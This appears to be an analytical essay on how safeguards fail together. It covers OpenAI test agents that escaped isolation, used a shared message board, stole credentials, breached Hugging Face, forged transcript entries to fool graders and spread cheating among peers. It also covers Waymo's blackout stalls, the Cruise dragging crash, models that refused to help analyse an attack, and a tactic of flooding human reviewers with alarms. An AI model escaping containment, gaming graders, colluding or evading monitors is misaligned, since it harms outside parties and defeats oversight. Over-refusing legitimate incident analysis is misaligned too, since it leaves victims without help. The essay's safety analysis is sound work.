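An agent that believes there is a second layer may try much harder, and cause more damage, than one that expects a single layer. The usual arithmetic for stacked safeguards leaves this out because it holds the attacker's effort fixed. A real check might well have caught the false answers, so this isn't a reason to leave out the second layer, but anyone adding one has reason to ask what else an agent could reach while trying to defeat it.

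### What earlier failures left behind

The first link in the sequence is fairly well documented. According to OpenAI, the agents that reached the internet on May 26 relied partly on information from the message board. Because isolation had failed, the board held useful notes, which helped the agents get past the network limits.

In July the order was reversed. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8, about 16 hours before the first message on a new board. So they didn't need a board to get past the network limits, and the shared server seems to better explain why both safeguards kept failing.

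The July 6 rebuild was an accidental test of whether the old notes mattered. It wiped the message board, much as loggers at Routt had cleared fallen timber before the fire, but within three days the agents had a new board and internet access. The old notes can't have caused the second round of failures.

Training may also have left a legacy that survived the rebuild. The agents that started the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that as training went on, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data with one another in ways they shouldn't. Some of this behavior had earned rewards. If training taught the model to look for such openings, that tendency was in its weights, which rebuilding a server wouldn't change.

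That is plausible but unproven. The same package server was still there, as were tasks that no agent could complete honestly. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the model without access to a message board or the internet, give it the same test on the same server, and see whether it behaved better.

The legacies at Hugging Face were more concrete. Agents took a key to the company's private network at 20:18 UTC on July 11 and used it at 22:59 the next day to reach internal source code. Changing the key within a day would have closed that route, though the agents might have found another. After Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, some agents noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one told the others. But this doesn't clearly show what revoking credentials achieves, because a large share of the agents had already stopped running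 early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

The best example of a legacy is the key stolen from OpenAI's package server on July 13. The agents that stole it left it in a part of the server that anybody on the network could read, together with code for using it. Six days later, agents built on a different model found both during a separate test and made themselves administrators. These later agents had not taken part in the theft, so neither a shared plan nor a single model's habits can explain how they got the key. The key was still there because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the theft.

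The key made the second failure easier, but perhaps not more likely. Agents had already gained administrator rights twice through other flaws, so these agents might have succeeded without the key.

### How long each failure lasted

The recovery window for each failure depended on how long people took to notice and repair it.

| Failure | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | May 12 | July 5 | 54 |
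| First administrator access | June 26 | July 5 | 9 |
| Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | July 13 | 2 |
| Internet access after the rebuild | July 8 | July 20 | 12 |
| Stolen server key | July 13 | July 20 | 7 |

People had noticed the earlier failures, though not the stolen key. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders linked the security alert to agents that were using the server to pass messages, and decided that the test could go on. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or didn't grasp what it meant. They repaired the flaw they could see, which erased the board by accident, and allowed testing to resume.

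After one failure is detected, another can still happen before the tests are stopped. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security software that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials. If they had, one failure would have disabled the safeguard meant to catch the next.

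OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects something worrying in an agent's reasoning or actions. For the more serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI had studied these agents closely by then, and a monitor built in response to an incident should be good at detecting that same incident.

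A long window isn't always harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police treated the tip as spam, and that Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

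That window was about five times as long as the one that allowed the attack on Hugging Face, but no second failure is known to have built on the false tip. A week was long enough for a stolen key to cause trouble because the next agent could use the key, whereas a message in a spam folder gave the next agent nothing to use.

### How the attack spread

Once an agent had shown that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, others quickly joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

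It would be easy to conclude that the message board corrupted honest agents, but the agents that found it weren't typical. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The relative chance that an unsolved task came up, compared with a solved one, is therefore

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with hopeless tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat, and they found the board by looking for one. Task difficulty partly explains why the agents misbehaved together, just as difficulty partly explains why separately written programs fail together.

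Experimenters can remove that selection by choosing which agents see a cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid reports 17 experiments, planned in advance, with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

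Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and agents carried the habit of cheating over to new tasks. If agents behave the same way outside these experiments, the record of a cheat is itself a legacy, and a developer would have to remove the record as well as refuse the reward. Vaid's results make it much more believable that the board itself spread misconduct in July. They can't show how much it did so, because cheating on a set task is less extreme than breaking into a company, and OpenAI has locked away the model behind most of the attack.

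A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. One noticed exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them and decided that this wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a human, or raised the matter on the message board instead.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied this kind of neglect in teams of agents doing software and consulting work (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). The teams acted less safely than single agents, and much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help.

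Those teams had been set up for a shared job. In July the agents had separate tasks and shouldn't have been in contact, so OpenAI could hardly have appointed a safety lead for them. Still, one exchange suggests that clear authority can restrain even a group like this. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent refused, calling it social engineering, and the first obeyed. The same habit of deference also did harm. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

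The study may also apply to OpenAI's staff. Three groups saw warning signs between late May and July 5, and none of them stopped the tests permanently. Each may have left the problem to someone else, or the information may not have reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI's plan to specify who must respond to such incidents, and who can halt a test, would help in either case.

### Live internet access

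Agents other than OpenAI's also caused trouble on real computers that summer. The UK AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity evaluation on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. That test ran with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off.

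Anthropic's unintended actions also depended on a connection to real websites, and in October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Live internet access was a common cause, which explains the similarity between these incidents more simply than one having led to another. Nothing in these accounts suggests that one organisation's incident left anything behind that helped cause another's.

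The condition wasn't quite the same everywhere. The institute had chosen to allow internet access, while OpenAI had tried to block it but overlooked a route through the package server. An instruction to turn off internet access would not have helped OpenAI, which believed it had already done so. Its new rules for high-risk tests also forbid indirect routes through other machines.

### Linked, but compound?

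The July failures fit a linked sequence better than any of the earlier AI cases do. They left identifiable legacies, and one of these, the stolen key, was still there when it contributed to a later failure. However, there is no comparison run in which only one safeguard failed.

The incident itself could have provided part of the comparison. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 found the message board. If agents that reached the internet but never saw the board also attacked outside companies, the board mattered less than it seems. But Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

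OpenAI could run the comparison on a sealed copy of the system, with an imitation Hugging Face inside. Some groups of agents would have a route to the imitation site but no message board, and others would have both. A group with only the board would be less useful here because it couldn't attack the site. Any extra attacks in the groups with both would measure how much failed isolation adds once the network limits have failed.

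In the closest test OpenAI has reported, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use could reduce agents' tendency to compromise computers outside their task more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the safeguards OpenAI left out of the test that led to the break-in would have helped a great deal, but it doesn't show whether one failure made another worse.

The case for a compound disturbance, in which recovery changes, is weaker. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI resumed testing in two days. After July 20, it rebuilt a whole computing cluster, stopped all use of the research model and kept ExploitGym switched off. But the second break-in was much larger, and OpenAI had become more cautious, so recovery would probably have taken longer even if nothing had remained from the first.

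Agents could also have slowed recovery by falsifying the records that investigators needed. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain a false entry that an agent planted to fool the automatic grader. The false entries Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would be harder to spot. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors read a different record.

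AI safeguards also slowed Hugging Face's recovery. The company wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The delay seems to have been short, but a company without such a model might have taken longer to disable its stolen credentials.

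## Driverless cars in a power cut and after a crash

The AI models that refused to help Hugging Face study a break-in to its systems applied a sensible precaution at the wrong moment. Two precautions that driverless cars take have done harm in San Francisco. In December 2025, cars that stopped to request human help blocked roads during a power cut. In October 2023, a car that had just hit a pedestrian tried to pull over and dragged her along the road.

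### Dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. That figure comes from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the company's rides.

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo, this caused few problems in the first few hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most places the next day.

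According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The company had added the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and was only now adjusting them for a much larger fleet.

The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Some cars stopped more than once, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

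Waymo didn't say how many such stops it has on an ordinary Saturday, and some of the 1,593 had nothing to do with dark signals. For a rough comparison, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. The true increase may well be larger, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

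### How a short surge makes a long queue

Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and receive 80 on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests varies from minute to minute with a standard deviation of about √80, or 9. A minute with 150 requests would be almost eight standard deviations above average, so a manager could expect never to see one. But a power cut that disrupts hundreds of cars at once could easily produce 150 requests in a minute.

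The table follows an invented surge of 150 requests a minute that lasts ten minutes.

| Minutes since the surge began | New requests per minute | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 150 | 250 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 80 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 80 | 300 | 3 minutes |
| 35 | 80 | 0 | None |

The queue grows by 50 a minute during the surge but shrinks by only 20 a minute afterwards, so ten minutes of extra requests cause 35 minutes of delay. The time needed to clear the queue is

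surge length × (surge rate − capacity) ÷ (capacity − normal rate) = 10 × 50 ÷ 20 = 25 minutes

If the staff normally received 95 requests a minute instead of 80, the same queue would take 100 minutes to clear. A help desk that runs close to capacity on a normal day recovers very slowly from a surge, even though it looks efficient.

Limited staff capacity can create an interaction between cars that never come near each other. Suppose dark signals in one district add 20 requests a minute to the usual 80, and dark signals in another district also add 20. Either district alone brings the total to 100, the most the staff can handle. Both together bring it to 120, and the queue grows by 20 a minute. Applied to queue growth, the interaction test gives I = 20 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 20. The cars in the two districts compete for the same staff and don't back each other up, so this isn't the false alarm that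 redundant safeguards produce.

KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio can't show whether Waymo had enough operators that evening, because its filing doesn't give the rate of requests or how long each one took to answer. Unlike the queue in the example, the real queue could not grow longer than the number of cars, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests.

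### Was the queue to blame?

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.

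SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says Waymo blamed both the stalled cars and the slow hotline on the surge in requests. If so, the surge stranded cars and also made it harder to get them moved. Stranded cars may also have stranded others, because Waymo lists traffic congestion among the causes of its stops.

But some of the trouble started before the surge. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic, more than two and a half hours before the time Waymo gives for the rise in requests. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

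The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car with a poor connection could wait a long time for help even if staff were free. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention the networks. It could use its own logs to find out how much each contributed, by separating the time each request took to arrive from the time it then waited for a person.

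Reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The surge may not have ended by then, because the lights were still out and cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark intersections. The late peak therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the queue outlasted the surge.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The available evidence seems to support this. Each car followed a cautious rule that made sense for one car, but the company had put more cars on the road than the rule could handle.

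### Fewer requests or more staff

At a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, Waymo refused to disclose how many stops its cars had made, claiming the figure was confidential. It published the number three weeks later. It also said it had installed an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals, and that staff could now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would ask for help less often.

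These changes should help more than a modest increase in staff. In the example above, an alert that ended the surge after five minutes would halve the longest queue, and a change that kept requests below 100 a minute would prevent a queue. The risk is that a car will cross an intersection when a person would have told it to wait. Waymo introduced the checks to prevent such crossings, but it hasn't shown how often they did.

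At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. Since July 2026, California law has required driverless-car companies to run a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Legislators passed that law in 2024, before the power cut. SFMTA asked the CPUC to go further and require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Before deciding on another Waymo request in August 2026, CPUC staff asked the company for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

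Marking blackouts does not address other conditions that many cars encounter at once. On November 18, 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The flooding was a shared deployment condition, like the live internet access that agents exploited in July, and cars running the same software were likely to have the same difficulty with it.

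Less than a week later, Waymo announced that it would pause rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Taking the cars off the road works against any kind of surge, including kinds nobody has thought of, but only if somebody can forecast the cause, and nobody forecast the substation fire.

### The Cruise crash

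Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which hit her too. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
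|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hit her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moved off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detected a fault in the rotation of its wheels and began to stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest |

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay where they were after a serious frontal collision like this one, but to move to the outermost lane after a less serious one, to reduce the risk of another crash. The software used its latest tracking of nearby objects to determine where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

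So the car pulled over, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and dragging her with it. Exponent found no broken sensors and no software faults that could have contributed. The car carried out the manoeuvre as designed, but its designers had meant it for a different kind of collision.

The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it didn't need to move even after a side impact. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't classify the position as a suitable place to stop. Exponent calls the misread collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had read the collision correctly or the map had been right.

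The two errors had no obvious connection. One came from a blocked view and the other from a label that somebody had got wrong. Safeguards can fail together without sharing a weakness. If enough cars drive enough miles, unrelated errors will occasionally coincide, and this can do terrible harm even if it happens only once.

A safeguard against mechanical trouble finally stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault without ever recognising that a person was underneath. Without that fault, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The wheel monitor therefore had a buffering effect, although nobody had designed it to protect pedestrians.

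Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her after the Nissan did. Koopman argues that the Cruise car had been tracking a pedestrian stuck in traffic in the next lane and should have treated this as a danger before anyone was hurt. Cruise paid for Exponent's report and supplied its data, which is a reason for caution about the conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The report is more convincing on the dragging, because those findings were bad for Cruise. It says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

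### Worse than having no safeguard

The harm in this crash was greater than it would have been without any safeguards, which is unusual even when a stack of them fails. A car with no pull-over manoeuvre would have stopped on impact and stayed there. The woman would still have been injured in the two collisions, but she would not have been dragged.

This makes the crash a good example of a linked disturbance. The first collision put her in the Cruise car's lane, and the second left her under the car, with the collision mislabelled in its software. Because of that legacy, an ordinarily harmless manoeuvre injured her again. The evidence is better than for the July break-in, because the software's rules specify what the car would have done if it had classified the collision correctly.

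It's harder to say whether the crash was also a compound disturbance. The dragging may well have slowed the woman's recovery, but neither report follows her treatment. The company's recovery is better documented. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to show officials a full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials at three meetings from seeing the video clearly.

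On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, its chief executive resigned, and it later cut its workforce by 24%. The law firm that investigated for Cruise called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks the failure to disclose damaged the company more than the crash did.

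If they are right, a second failure during the recovery window changed the state the company recovered to, as the ecologists' definition requires. But Cruise had no similar crash after which it told regulators everything at once, so there is nothing to compare this case with. Cruise might have lost its permits anyway because its car had dragged an injured woman.

### Waiting for a person or acting alone

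Waymo's cars stood still because they were waiting for a person. Cruise's car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and remote staff connected to it only when it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to start moving again so soon because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision.

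That is good advice for a single crash, but it depends on someone being free to answer. An earthquake that caused dozens of minor collisions would leave dozens of cars waiting for the same people, possibly with the phone network down. Developers need more spare staff if they make cars wait more often. They can reduce that need by making cars wait less often, but then the software must be better at detecting when it has misinterpreted something.

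The power cut was a single disturbance with a common cause, like the wind that felled the trees at Routt. The more interesting resemblance is that a car needing a remote worker depends on outside help to recover, as the pines there depended on seed from outside. The more cars are stranded, the longer each one has to wait. Waymo's updates make its cars a little less dependent on outside help, and so a little more like the aspen, which could regrow without it.

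Waymo could show how much the shared queue slowed recovery by replaying the evening's requests in a simulation with unlimited staff. Any stops that remained would be due to the power cut itself, traffic or poor connections. Until somebody does this, the power cut is only a plausible case of simultaneous failures slowing recovery.

### Cars and chatbots

A filter on a chatbot usually has a safe option, because refusing to answer changes little. A driverless car has no such option, because stopping can block an ambulance and moving can injure someone. AI agents are in between. Halting an agent before it starts a task is usually harmless, but halting it halfway through moving a company's records could leave some of them missing from both the old and new locations.

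Staffing limits both driverless cars and AI safeguards. Developers can run more copies of a classifier when traffic rises, but they can't do the same with the people who review what it flags. Judges like Yang's refer some actions to a human, and a company could staff for the usual rate if the referrals arrived at random. But if a software update made thousands of agents behave oddly in the same hour, the reviewers would face a surge of referrals, as Waymo's remote staff did with requests from its cars.

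Unlike a power cut, an attacker could deliberately time a surge to overwhelm the reviewers of AI agents, triggering hundreds of harmless alarms and slipping in the dangerous action while they are busy. The surge only causes delay if the agent has to wait for approval, but it lets the action through if the agent can proceed unless a reviewer objects in time.
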